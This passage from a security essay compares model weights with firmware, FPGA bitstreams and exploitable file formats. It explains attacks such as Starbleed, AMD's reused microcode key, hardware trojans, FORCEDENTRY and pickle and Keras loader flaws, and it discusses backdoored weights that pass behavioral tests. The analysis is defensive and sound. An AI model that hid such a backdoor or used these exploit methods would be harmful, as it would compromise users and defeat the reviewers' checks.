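Engineers routinely install files that they can't read but that control how a machine behaves. Wi-Fi cards, processors and industrial controllers all depend on such files. People who hold the third view put weights in the same group. They think what hardware engineers have learned about handling these files matters more than whether weights are code or data.

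The closest hardware parallel is the FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the user sets after it leaves the factory. It has a grid of small logic cells with adjustable wiring between them. A file called the bitstream determines what each cell computes and which cells connect. The most common type loses these settings when the power goes off, so it loads the bitstream from a separate memory chip each time it starts. The same FPGA can process radio signals with one bitstream and run a medical device with another.

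### Four bits that make a gate

Most logic cells contain a lookup table, which is a very small memory. A table with two inputs stores one bit for each of the four input combinations and outputs the bit for the current combination.

| x1 | x2 | Output with 0001 stored | Output with 0111 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 0001 stored, the cell is an AND gate. Changing the middle two bits to 1 makes it an OR gate, much as changing b from −1.5 to −0.5 did in the one-number program. The lookup table's 16 possible settings cover every function of two inputs, including "exactly one of the two" (0110), which no value of b could produce.

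The chip looks up these four bits, as a shop's software looks up a price, and never runs them as instructions. But an engineer would say that the chip contains an AND gate, and *The Unpatchable Silicon*, by Ender, Moradi and Paar, compares the whole bitstream to the "binary code" of software. Both "code" and "data" are defensible labels, but an engineer can't work out from the label how to protect the file.

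### Starbleed and the order of checks

A bitstream needs protection because the memory chip that holds it is often easy to read or rewrite. Someone who can change the bitstream can add a hidden circuit or create short circuits that damage the FPGA. Manufacturers therefore began to encrypt bitstreams around 2000. Xilinx, which had about half of the FPGA market, designed its 7-Series chips to decrypt the bitstream with a key stored on the chip and to detect changes with a keyed checksum.

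In 2020, Ender and colleagues published Starbleed, an attack on both protections. It exploits the commands that come before the logic cell settings in a bitstream, such as an order to write a value to a particular register, which is a small storage location on the chip. In the encryption mode that Xilinx used, flipping a bit in one encrypted block flips the same bit in the next block after decryption. An attacker who knows the layout can therefore alter a command without knowing the key.

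The altered command made the chip write 32 bits of the decrypted design to a register that normally holds a startup address. The chip then detected a wrong checksum and reset itself. The reset didn't clear that register, so a second bitstream could read out the 32 bits. Each round took 7.9 milliseconds, and recovering a complete design from one of the chips took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The attackers could also use the chip to encrypt their own files. Because the key for the checksum was inside the encrypted part of the bitstream, they could make the checksum match, and the chip accepted the result as genuine.

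Starbleed has more in common with a loader exploit than with a behavioral backdoor. It abused the commands that surround the design and the circuits that process them, and it worked regardless of what the design did. Ender and colleagues trace it partly to the chip acting on commands before checking them. A user should likewise verify a model file's hash or signature before the loader parses any of it, because a loader exploit may finish before a later check fails.

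Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after receiving the report but couldn't patch it, because the faulty protocol is part of the silicon. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) said that only replacing the chip would remove the flaw. Ender and colleagues could not mount the attack on Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out FPGAs but keeps control of the final file. According to its *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, a customer submits a design checkpoint, an intermediate form of the circuit, and AWS turns it into a compiled, encrypted and signed image. Customers never see or handle the bitstream, according to an answer about an older version of the service on AWS re:Post, the company's support forum. The guide doesn't describe any security checks on the designs, so this arrangement shows that AWS controls how the file is made, but not that it reviews what the circuit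 does.

A model platform that worked this way would refuse finished weights, accept only training data and code, and do the training itself. This would be too expensive for large models. Hugging Face's conversion service offers much less control, since it copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor.

### Firmware that its distributors can't read

Manufacturers often release the firmware for a disk or a Wi-Fi card only as a "blob", a binary file without source code, which the operating system loads onto the device at startup. This was awkward for Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux and promises to keep it "100% free", meaning that anyone may study and change it, because some hardware doesn't work without its blob.

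In Debian's *General Resolution* (2022), the project's developers voted to put non-free firmware on the official installation images, replacing the images without it. The winning option also added a sentence to the project's Social Contract to allow this, so it needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above". It got 289 votes to 63. The runner-up, which would have kept an installer without non-free firmware as an alternative, lost to the winner by 169 votes to 163. An option to keep such firmware off the official images lost to "none of the above".

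Debian's developers attached conditions, including that the installer show users which firmware it has loaded and store that information on the new system. Where possible, users can turn the firmware off, and they should receive security updates for it as for other software. None of these measures requires anyone to read the firmware's code. A company could keep a similar record for weights, listing which models each system runs, where they came from and how to disable them. Debian's developers have also debated AI models, but mostly over what a free license requires.

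Commercial distributors are in a similar position. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, says in its notice *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control over binary blobs" from other vendors. In most cases, it merely passes them on to customers. The notice concerns a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that carry out their more complex operations. Microcode runs beneath the operating system, and users can't read the updates, so they depend heavily on the processor's check that an update carries AMD's signature.

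That check was faulty for years. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who discovered the flaw. A digital signature usually covers a short hash of a file rather than the file itself, so it should be practically impossible to make two files with the same hash. AMD had calculated the hash with CMAC, a function that lets people who share a secret key check each other's messages. Anyone who has the key can make a different file give the same result.

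Each processor had to contain the shared key, so extracting it from one chip would compromise the rest. The researchers noticed that the key from an old chip was the example key printed in a US government standards document. AMD had reused it from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth. The researchers could use it to write microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's. A demonstration patch, described in an earlier message archived by Openwall (2025), made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, while marking the number as invalid.

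AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity because an attacker first needs administrator access to the machine. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to a notice from the server maker MiTAC, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix that December. The flaw became public on February 3, 2025. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that, as of April 2026, a complete fix still required an update from each computer or motherboard maker.

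Linux developers added another check, so that Linux loads AMD microcode on affected processors only if its hash, calculated with a sound function, is on a list of known patches. A company can do the same for weights by recording the hash of the version it tested and refusing to load anything else. This would catch the one-byte change that turned the 88-byte file from a plain AND into a backdoored one. Neither this check nor a signature would help if the tested version already had the backdoor.

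### Tampered chips and golden references

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that adds or removes functions or makes the chip less reliable. Hardware trojans became a concern because many companies design chips but pay outside factories, often abroad, to make them. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) noted that all known examples came from academic research. Work on detecting them was therefore largely a precaution.

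They designed their own trojan to survive inspection under a microscope. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Swapping the type of dopant in parts of an inverter, a gate that normally outputs the opposite of its input, could make it always output 1 without changing the wires or the shapes of the transistors.

They then applied the idea to a random-number generator derived from an Intel design. The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a hidden value c with a hidden key K:

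r = AES_K(c)

Normally, K and c are both 128 bits long and unpredictable. The trojan fixes K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows. For n = 32, the attacker has about 4.3 billion possible outputs to try instead of 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). An ordinary computer can try them all quickly, so keys made with these numbers offer little protection. However, the encryption scrambles the output so well that it passed the US standards institute's randomness tests, and the modified design passed the chip's built-in self-test. Behavioral backdoors in model weights can also pass the tests meant to catch problems.

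Several detection methods compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip, one known to contain no malicious changes. Golden chips are difficult to obtain. The standard approach is to take a few chips apart, photograph their layers and compare the photographs with the design, which destroys those chips. Becker and colleagues expected dopant changes to escape this inspection. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that these changes are visible with an electron microscope or an ion beam, but the layer that shows them can require up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

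*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos et al., 2023) tested the photographic comparison on four real chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers. Moos, who had designed the chips, could no longer alter them, so he altered their design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. The rest of the team then looked for mismatches without knowing where they were. Of the ten mismatches on each chip, four were places where the chip contained a logic cell but the altered file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip and the file contained different logic cells.

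| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |
| All | 3,410,580 | 16 of 16 | 21 of 24 | 517 |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive. The three misses were all on the chip with the smallest features, and the researchers think better images would help. But only about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, and dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Photographing a chip took about 23 to 53 hours.

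The method assumes that the original layout is free of backdoors, as Puschner and colleagues state. If a dishonest employee had put a trojan in the design, it would appear in both the file and the chip, so the two would match.

### Which controls carry over to weights

FPGA and firmware security relies on a few controls that work without reading the file. These controls limit who can make or supply it, verify signatures, restrict what the device can reach, and compare the product with a trusted reference.

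Tampering after publication is much easier to detect in weights than in chips, because the published file can serve as the golden copy. A laptop can hash the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in minutes without destroying anything, and a single changed bit gives a different hash. Hashing also avoids the false alarms that dust can cause when chips are inspected.

Weights are also easier to isolate than firmware. The operating system can't confine a processor's microcode, which runs beneath it. A Wi-Fi card's firmware is a better comparison, because many computers can limit which parts of memory the card may access. Weights run inside an ordinary program, whose permissions the user can restrict much more finely, though an agent needs some of those permissions to be useful.

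Controlling where files come from works less well for weights. AMD is the only legitimate supplier of microcode for its processors, and a handful of companies make most FPGAs, but anyone can publish weights on Hugging Face. A rule to accept files only from known makers excludes no legitimate microcode. For weights, the same rule would exclude many small publishers, most of them presumably honest, and favor large companies whether or not their models are safer.

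### No design to compare with

Bitstreams and weights are opaque for different reasons. Xilinx bitstreams are opaque because the company keeps the format of its logic-cell settings secret. Those settings encode the netlist, which lists a circuit's gates and connections. Researchers have worked out parts of the format, and someone who has mapped a bitstream back to its circuit can see that a given cell is an AND gate.

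The situation is reversed for weights. The safetensors format is fully documented, and anyone can print the four-billionth parameter of Qwen2.5-7B, but no documentation describes what that parameter contributes to the model's replies. Thurnherr and Riesen could recover source programs from some of Tracr's weights, but Tracr had compiled those weights from source programs.

Model weights differ from firmware in that they are opaque to their makers as well as their users. Someone at AMD can read AMD's microcode. Red Hat can't inspect a firmware blob, but it can refer customers to the vendor, whose engineers can find the faulty line in the source. Alibaba's engineers know a great deal about how they trained Qwen, but they have no source code that spells out the function it learned.

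This also limits the use of a golden reference. An engineer can compare a chip with its layout, the layout with the circuit description, and the circuit description with written requirements. Weights can usually be compared only with the published file. The training data and code that produced that file don't specify what the finished model should do on every input. Repeating the training would rarely verify the file either, because random choices and tiny differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights.

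Fine-tuned models are even harder to check against a reference, because fine-tuning can legitimately change every parameter of the base model. Puschner and colleagues searched for 40 differences between files and chips that should otherwise have matched. A reviewer comparing a fine-tuned model with its base might find seven billion differences, with no design to show which ones are legitimate. Comparison with a reference can reveal tampering that happened after publication, but not a backdoor introduced earlier by the publisher or by someone who poisoned the training data. Finding such a backdoor requires evidence about the function the model learned, which scanners try to provide.

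### Whether weights need their own class

Skeptics can reply that firmware and microcode are code, and that "opaque artifact" is just another name for a third-party program. Programmers write firmware, processors run it, and Debian needed a vote on it because its rules for free software applied. If being unreadable were enough to create a new class, most commercial programs would belong to it, since customers receive them without source code. Security teams call those programs code and already check their signatures, prefer known vendors and restrict permissions.

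The objection is sound for firmware, but weights are different because no source code exists for a trained model's behavior. A large customer can negotiate to inspect a firmware vendor's source code, and a court can order the vendor to produce it, but neither can do this for a model's behavior. If a company requires code review before deployment, nobody can meet that requirement for weights, and its staff will probably approve them without a meaningful review. If the company instead classes weights as data and validates only their format, it will let backdoors through.

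A separate class would let the company ask for evidence it can get, such as the file's origin, its hash, the permissions of the software around it and the results of behavioral tests. This is a good practical reason for the third view. But hardware engineers can trust their controls more, because someone can read the design. When AMD replaced its faulty hash function, its engineers could point to the change and explain why it worked. A publisher who retrains a backdoored model can show that the known trigger no longer works, but has no comparable way to show that the backdoor is gone.

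## Data formats that became attack surfaces, from Office macros to fonts

The view that weights are data depends on the file format staying passive. Safetensors dates only from 2022, but documents, pictures and fonts have a much longer record. Most people treated these files as harmless, yet attackers found ways to run code with them. Some formats included a programming language. Others did not, but bugs in the programs that read them let attackers corrupt memory. In one attack, the attackers used such a bug to build a small computer out of ordinary decompression steps.

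### Formats with a language built in

A macro is a small program inside an Office document that automates a chore, such as filling in a form. Word let some macros run as soon as someone opened the document. In 1995, the Concept virus used this feature to copy itself from one Word document to the next. In 1999, Melissa also emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. In both cases, Word ran the macros as its designers intended, but the people opening the files thought they were only reading a document.

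Office later disabled macros by default but showed a banner with a button to enable them, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. Microsoft (2016) reported that 98% of the Office-targeted threats its email protection service detected used macros.

Microsoft removed the button in 2022, as its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet, and Office now blocks macros in files with this label. A user can still remove the label in the file's properties. Macros also run if a trusted publisher has signed them or the file is in a trusted folder. The block reached preview users in April 2022. Microsoft suspended it in early July, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and resumed it later that month. Some business versions of Office didn't get it until January 2023.

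Attackers began moving away from macros before the block reached most users. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Windows labeled the container but not the document inside it, and a shortcut could start a program without any macro. Because the figures end before most users had the block, they mainly reflect a response to Microsoft's announcements. They also count campaigns rather than infections, so they don't show how much safer users became.

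The Windows Metafile, a picture format from around 1990, had a less obvious language, made up of drawing commands such as "draw a line" or "fill a rectangle". Because the file stores these commands instead of the colored dots of a photograph, the picture stays sharp at any size. Each record in the file contains a length, the number of a Windows function and the data for that function, according to Virus Bulletin's *Inside the Windows Meta File format* (2006). In *Inside the WMF Backdoor*, Russinovich (2006) calls a Metafile a script.

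One of these functions, SetAbortProc, was for cancelling print jobs rather than drawing. Early versions of Windows couldn't print and check for a click on "Cancel" at the same time, so a program gave Windows a short routine to call during printing, which reported whether to stop. Microsoft's developers included SetAbortProc when they made Windows' drawing functions available to Metafiles. For a Metafile, Windows took the routine's code from the picture file itself and ran it between drawing commands. Toulouse (2006) says in *Looking at the WMF issue, how did it get there?*, Microsoft's account of the flaw, that the operating system completely trusted Metafile records at the time.

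By late December 2005, attackers were using Windows Metafile pictures to take over Windows XP computers that had every available update, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows Metafile handler SETABORTPROC GDI Escape vulnerability* (2005). Internet Explorer ignored the dangerous type of record, SetAbortProc, but a web page could make it pass the picture to the Windows Picture and Fax Viewer, which ran the attacker's code while converting the picture for printing. Blocking files by extension didn't help much, because a Metafile named as a JPEG still worked. Microsoft's patch disabled SetAbortProc in Metafiles and left the rest of the format unchanged.

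Steve Gibson, a security commentator, suspected that Microsoft had planted the feature as a secret backdoor, partly because his test file worked only when he gave a record certain invalid lengths. Russinovich found a more ordinary reason why the lengths mattered. Windows doesn't call the routine after the last record. Gibson's file had only one record, and the invalid lengths made Windows act as if more followed. Russinovich also noted that Wine, a project that recreates Windows' functions for other operating systems, had copied the flaw. Wine's programmers knew the design well enough to rebuild it but apparently didn't notice that it let a picture run code.

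### Bugs in the programs that read files

A TrueType font contains the outline of each letter and short programs that adjust the outlines so that small text stays legible. These programs are code, as Office macros are, but a correct interpreter only lets them do arithmetic and move points in an outline. The greater danger was a bug in the software that read the font. For years, Windows ran that software in its kernel, the core of the operating system, which can access everything on the machine.

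In 2011, researchers found that the espionage program Duqu had infected computers through a Word document containing a malicious TrueType font. A flaw in the Windows kernel's font code let the attackers take control without a macro. Microsoft fixed the flaw that December, and Windows 10 later moved font parsing out of the kernel into a restricted process. Microsoft had already warned developers that bitmaps, metafiles and fonts should come from a trustworthy source, and the CERT Coordination Center quoted that warning in its 2005 note on metafiles. Few users could follow such advice, since documents and web pages come with their own fonts.

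Formats without a built-in language can fail in the same way. WebP, an image format, can compress pictures with Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. The file lists the lengths of the codes, and the decoder uses them to build lookup tables in a block of memory it has already reserved. The block was large enough for any valid list, but, as with Starbleed, the check came too late. The decoder built the tables before it checked the list, so an invalid list could make it write past the end of the block before it rejected the file.

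NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, used this bug against iPhones in 2023. According to Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, the bug wrote only one 32-bit value 88 bytes past the end of the block before the decoder stopped. The picture data that triggered it took up only 1,052 bytes of the 5.5-megabyte file. The rest was supposedly information from a camera. Reading it caused the phone to make nearly half a million memory allocations, which arranged the memory so that the stray value would do damage the attackers could use.

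WebP is a passive format, like safetensors. Treating model weights as data therefore requires both a passive format and a parser that follows the specification even when the file violates it.

### A scan format that became a computer

Two years earlier, Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, had found another NSO attack on the phone of a Saudi activist. It called the attack FORCEDENTRY and believed NSO had used it since at least February 2021. The attack arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the victim didn't have to tap anything.

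Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security research team, worked out how it did this. The attackers sent a PDF with a name ending in ".gif". Apple wanted GIFs to loop endlessly, so the phone made a new copy of each one before showing the message. The library that made the copy identified the format from the file's contents rather than its name, so it opened the file as a PDF. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans.

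JBIG2 saves space by storing one picture of a letter, such as "e", and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears on the page. It can also store the small differences between one "e" and another. The decoder combines these differences with the page bit by bit, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and XNOR gives the opposite.

In a correct decoder, these operations only change dots on the page. Apple's decoder had a bug that let its 32-bit count of stored shapes wrap around to a small number when the total grew too large, so the decoder reserved too little memory. The list of shapes then spilled into the record of the page's dimensions and replaced the height with a huge number, which let the decoder "draw" far outside the page, in other parts of the program's memory.

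The attackers still had to calculate where in memory to write. Attacks on web browsers can use JavaScript for this, but JBIG2 has no scripting language, so they built their own calculator from the logical operations. Two of these are enough to add a pair of bits:

| a | b | a AND b (carry) | a XOR b (last digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

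The last row is 1 + 1 = 2, which is 10 in binary. Adding longer numbers takes more steps of the same kind. XOR with a constant 1 flips a bit, and an AND followed by a flip makes a NAND gate. NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit. The attackers used more than 70,000 JBIG2 commands to make a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. It ran in a single pass through the image.

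Apple fixed the counter on September 13, 2021. It also reduced the number of formats that a supposed GIF could be decoded as and moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages.

The computation in FORCEDENTRY was harmless on its own, although the exploit is sometimes described as data turning into code. In a correct decoder, the same 70,000 commands could presumably still have added numbers on the page, but they would only have produced an odd picture. The attack needed the bug to extend what those commands could reach. Similarly, the programs that researchers have compiled into transformers perform computation but only affect the model's output.

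### The theory that every input is a program

Some security researchers think these cases follow from a general principle. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, write that "every input is in fact a program for its target". A program moves through a series of states as it reads a file, and the file's contents determine which operations it performs. This idea is central to language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which treats a program's acceptable inputs as a formal language whose grammar the program should enforce.

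*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) makes the idea more precise. A developer has an intended machine in mind and writes software that imitates it on a general-purpose computer. The computer can be in many more states than the intended machine. A bug may put it in a "weird state" that has no counterpart in the design. The software keeps processing input, but its usual operations now have effects that nobody planned. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, and the attacker programs it by sending more input. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the system's security rules. In FORCEDENTRY, the false page height created the weird state and the JBIG2 commands were the program.

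Dullien sees no mathematical distinction between code and data here, writing that "each side views what it can control as the program". On this theory weights are programs, but so is a holiday photograph, so the theory gives no special reason to isolate weights. Dullien adds that the difference between the two perspectives doesn't matter under normal conditions, because ordinary input can only move a correct program between states its developer intended. The security risk from a file depends on how much it can make the program that reads it do.

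The answer can depend on small choices in the software. Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. One version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start. A faster version uses linked lists, which store each pair with a number giving the location of the next pair. In both versions, the attacker may flip any single bit in the stored data at any time.

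In the linked-list version, the attacker changes one of these numbers by one. The server then reads one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server deletes what it treats as a pair, which overwrites the victim's password with a predictable number, 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

Dullien proves that no such trick works against the plain array. A flipped bit can change a stored password, but it doesn't reveal the password to an attacker who didn't already know it. At most, the flip helps the attacker as much as about 10,000 extra requests would, which is of little use when there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords. Both versions do the same job, so it was the linked lists that made the attack possible.

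LangSec researchers draw a similar lesson for file formats. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) ranks formats by how powerful a program must be to recognize valid files. Regular languages, the simplest, need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages also allow nesting, as in a list of lists. For the most complex formats, no program can always decide whether a file is valid. Bratus and colleagues recommend using regular languages or the simpler context-free ones and checking the input against the grammar. This leaves fewer weird states for an attacker to find, though it can't prevent every bug.

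Safetensors is simple in the everyday sense, but it doesn't meet this standard. Sassaman and colleagues place any format with length fields in a more complex class, because one value determines the structure of another part of the file. Bratus and colleagues warn especially about formats with several lengths that must agree, as they must in a safetensors header. Yet the loader can check these lengths with simple arithmetic, so a format's complexity class seems to be only a rough guide to its safety.

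The theory also explains little about behavioral backdoors, which can work without putting the software into a weird state. Even a perfect grammar for safetensors would accept the backdoored version of the 88-byte file.

### What the remedies imply for weights

When a feature is the problem, the natural remedy is to turn it off. Microsoft blocked macros by default and disabled SetAbortProc more firmly, and people could still share documents and pictures. This supports the view of weights as data, since a model's instructions can likewise be removed while its numbers are kept. Hugging Face's trust_remote_code flag takes the same approach and has the same weakness as the macro block, because people who need the feature will turn it on. But a user who refuses a model's Python files still has the learned function, which can't be switched off without losing the model.

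Sanitizing a file means rewriting it so that only the expected parts remain, as Chrome and Firefox do with fonts from web pages. But the sanitizer has to read the suspicious file first, which exposes it to attack. The Picture and Fax Viewer ran a Metafile's code while converting it, FORCEDENTRY began when the phone copied a GIF, and the safetensors conversion script could run code from the pickle it was supposed to replace. Conversion should therefore be done on a machine that holds no sensitive data or credentials. With that precaution, it supports the data view of the format. It doesn't remove a backdoor, because nobody knows which of seven billion numbers to leave out, so the opaque-artifact view is more useful for backdoors.

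Moving a parser out of the kernel or into a sandbox limits the damage when the parser fails. TensorFlow's developers recommend a sandbox because they consider models programs, but Apple built one, BlastDoor, for text messages and photographs, which hardly anyone calls programs. Isolation is compatible with all three views, though it fits most naturally with the hardware engineers' habit of restricting what an unreadable file can affect. Sandboxes can also fail. Beer found that the 2023 WebP attack ran inside BlastDoor and that the attackers had written their code to run there. Later crash logs strongly suggested that attackers could also reach the bug through a process outside the sandbox.

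Memory-safe languages such as Rust largely prevent a program from writing past the end of a block of memory, which would have stopped both the WebP and JBIG2 attacks at the first step. Google has replaced Chrome's web font library with one in Rust, and the safetensors reference loader has been in Rust from the start. Of all the remedies, this one most directly supports the data view, because it makes a loader more likely to do only what the format specifies. Memory safety can't help when the specification itself is unsafe. Wine's programmers reproduced the Metafile flaw in newly written code, and a pickle loader in Rust that followed the format would still let a stranger's file run code.

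## Attacks through model loaders and templates

A pickle file is a list of operations for a small machine built into Python. Most are harmless, such as putting a number on the machine's stack of working values, but one looks up a Python function by name and another calls it. Pickle needs these two because it can save almost any Python object, and many can be rebuilt only by calling the function that makes them.

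The complex number 1 + 2i is a harmless example. Leaving out some bookkeeping, Python can save it as six operations:

| Operation | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Look up the function named "complex" | complex |
| Add 1.0 | complex, 1.0 |
| Add 2.0 | complex, 1.0, 2.0 |
| Combine the last two values into a pair | complex, (1.0, 2.0) |
| Call the function with the pair | 1 + 2i |
| Stop and return the result | |

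An attacker can use the same operations but name a function that runs operating system commands. The loader is then working as designed. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this danger back to 2011.

Many popular models still use pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Those with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures don't show which file people loaded. A safer guide to exposure is the more than 400 million monthly downloads from repositories that offered only pickle.

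### PyTorch's restricted loader

In 2022, PyTorch's developers added a "weights only" mode, which still reads pickle but blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. They made it the default in version 2.6. The mode protects users only if the listed functions are harmless and the loader applies the list to every file it accepts.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a flaw in PyTorch's loader, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a model file run commands even in restricted mode. In the affected versions, up to 2.5.1, users had to turn this mode on themselves, so the flaw exposed people who had done so as a precaution. The advisory text in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe.

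Accounts of the cause differ. Zhou and Song (2025), who discovered the flaw, said in their conference talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that the restricted mode still accepted TorchScript files, which include a model's code. A developer commenting in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) attributed the flaw to an old tar-based format that PyTorch could only load without restrictions, and said that the fix added a check for it. On either account, the fault was that the loader accepted a kind of file that the approved list didn't control.

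OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two other flaws in the same mode. The loader didn't check that an operation for adding entries to a dictionary was acting on a dictionary, and it didn't check that the file held as much data as it declared. Either flaw could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. PyTorch's developers fixed both in version 2.10.0. The safetensors loader also has to compare declared and actual sizes, but it has no dictionary operation to misuse.

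The restricted mode also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the default restrictions would block. Many of these models needed functions from ordinary Python libraries such as NumPy, which does arithmetic on arrays. The share might differ among less popular repositories.

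When the restriction stops a model from loading, the easiest fix is to turn it off. The developers of flair, a library for processing text, did this for all their users. Hugging Face's scanner then flagged a popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes source code to list the classes and functions a genuine model needs for each library, and blocks everything else during loading. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. It added about 2.6% to loading time. Blocking one harmless model in five would still push some users back to unrestricted loading, and Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could try to build an attack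 from the permitted functions.

### JSON files that could call functions

Moving away from pickle doesn't help if the new format can also name functions. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost), then looked for flaws in two tools advertised as restoring complete models securely. One was Keras's "safe mode", which is supposed to block the code stored in Lambda layers. The other was Skops, a library Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. Both tools describe the model's structure in JSON.

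The table lists the six flaws the researchers found. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a test file for each one to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The last column shows how the site's scanners labeled each file.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Anything the JSON calls a layer is a layer. Keras also accepted ordinary Python functions. | Unsafe |
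| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | Keras's own functions are harmless. One of them could turn safe mode off. | None |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Safe mode covers older HDF5 files. Keras ignored the setting without a warning. | Unsafe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Checking an object's type is enough. The file could also choose which of its attributes to use. | Safe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | The name that Skops checks is the name it uses. It used only the last part. | Safe |
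| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | The file is in Skops format. Otherwise, the tool for writing model descriptions silently switched to pickle-based loading. | Unsafe |

The first two flaws show how hard it is to repair this kind of loader. After the first report, Keras's developers restricted the loader mainly to functions in Keras itself. The researchers then found Keras functions that an attacker could use, and the developers had to tighten the rules again. They also fixed the third flaw, which Google's security team had declined to treat as a bug. The fixes may spread slowly, because versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

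Four of the six flaws came from how the tools handled JSON. The loader read names from a text file and turned them into function calls. Pickle is dangerous for the same reason. The other two flaws came from support for older formats that could contain pickled code, so dropping those formats would have prevented them.

XGBoost also saves models as JSON, but the file doesn't need to name functions because all XGBoost models have the same basic structure, which the library's own code supplies. XGBoost's developers still recommend pickle for some distributed training, because the JSON file leaves out some training settings.

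### When a scanner says "Safe"

Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face had documented scanning; Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub did not. PyTorch Hub downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its code without any automated check.

Hugging Face's scanners labeled two of the six test files "Safe". Both were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced but none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue", and JFrog's reported "not a model". A third scanner classified files by their extension, so it recognized a malicious pickle when the name ended in .pkl but labeled the same file "not a pickle" when the name ended in .skops.

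The three "Unsafe" labels are also weaker evidence of detection than they appear. As a control, the researchers uploaded Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog labeled these unsafe too and reported that they contained malicious code. Its correct label for the HDF5 test file, which also used a Lambda layer, is therefore weak evidence that it could recognize an attack.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and asked how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that loaded a shared model. On a scale from 1 to 10, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when Keras's safe mode was on, and the number worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's restricted mode raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0, perhaps because its name doesn't include the word "safe", or because its users must get the model's code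 separately. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for practitioners in general.

### Arithmetic errors in a GGUF loader

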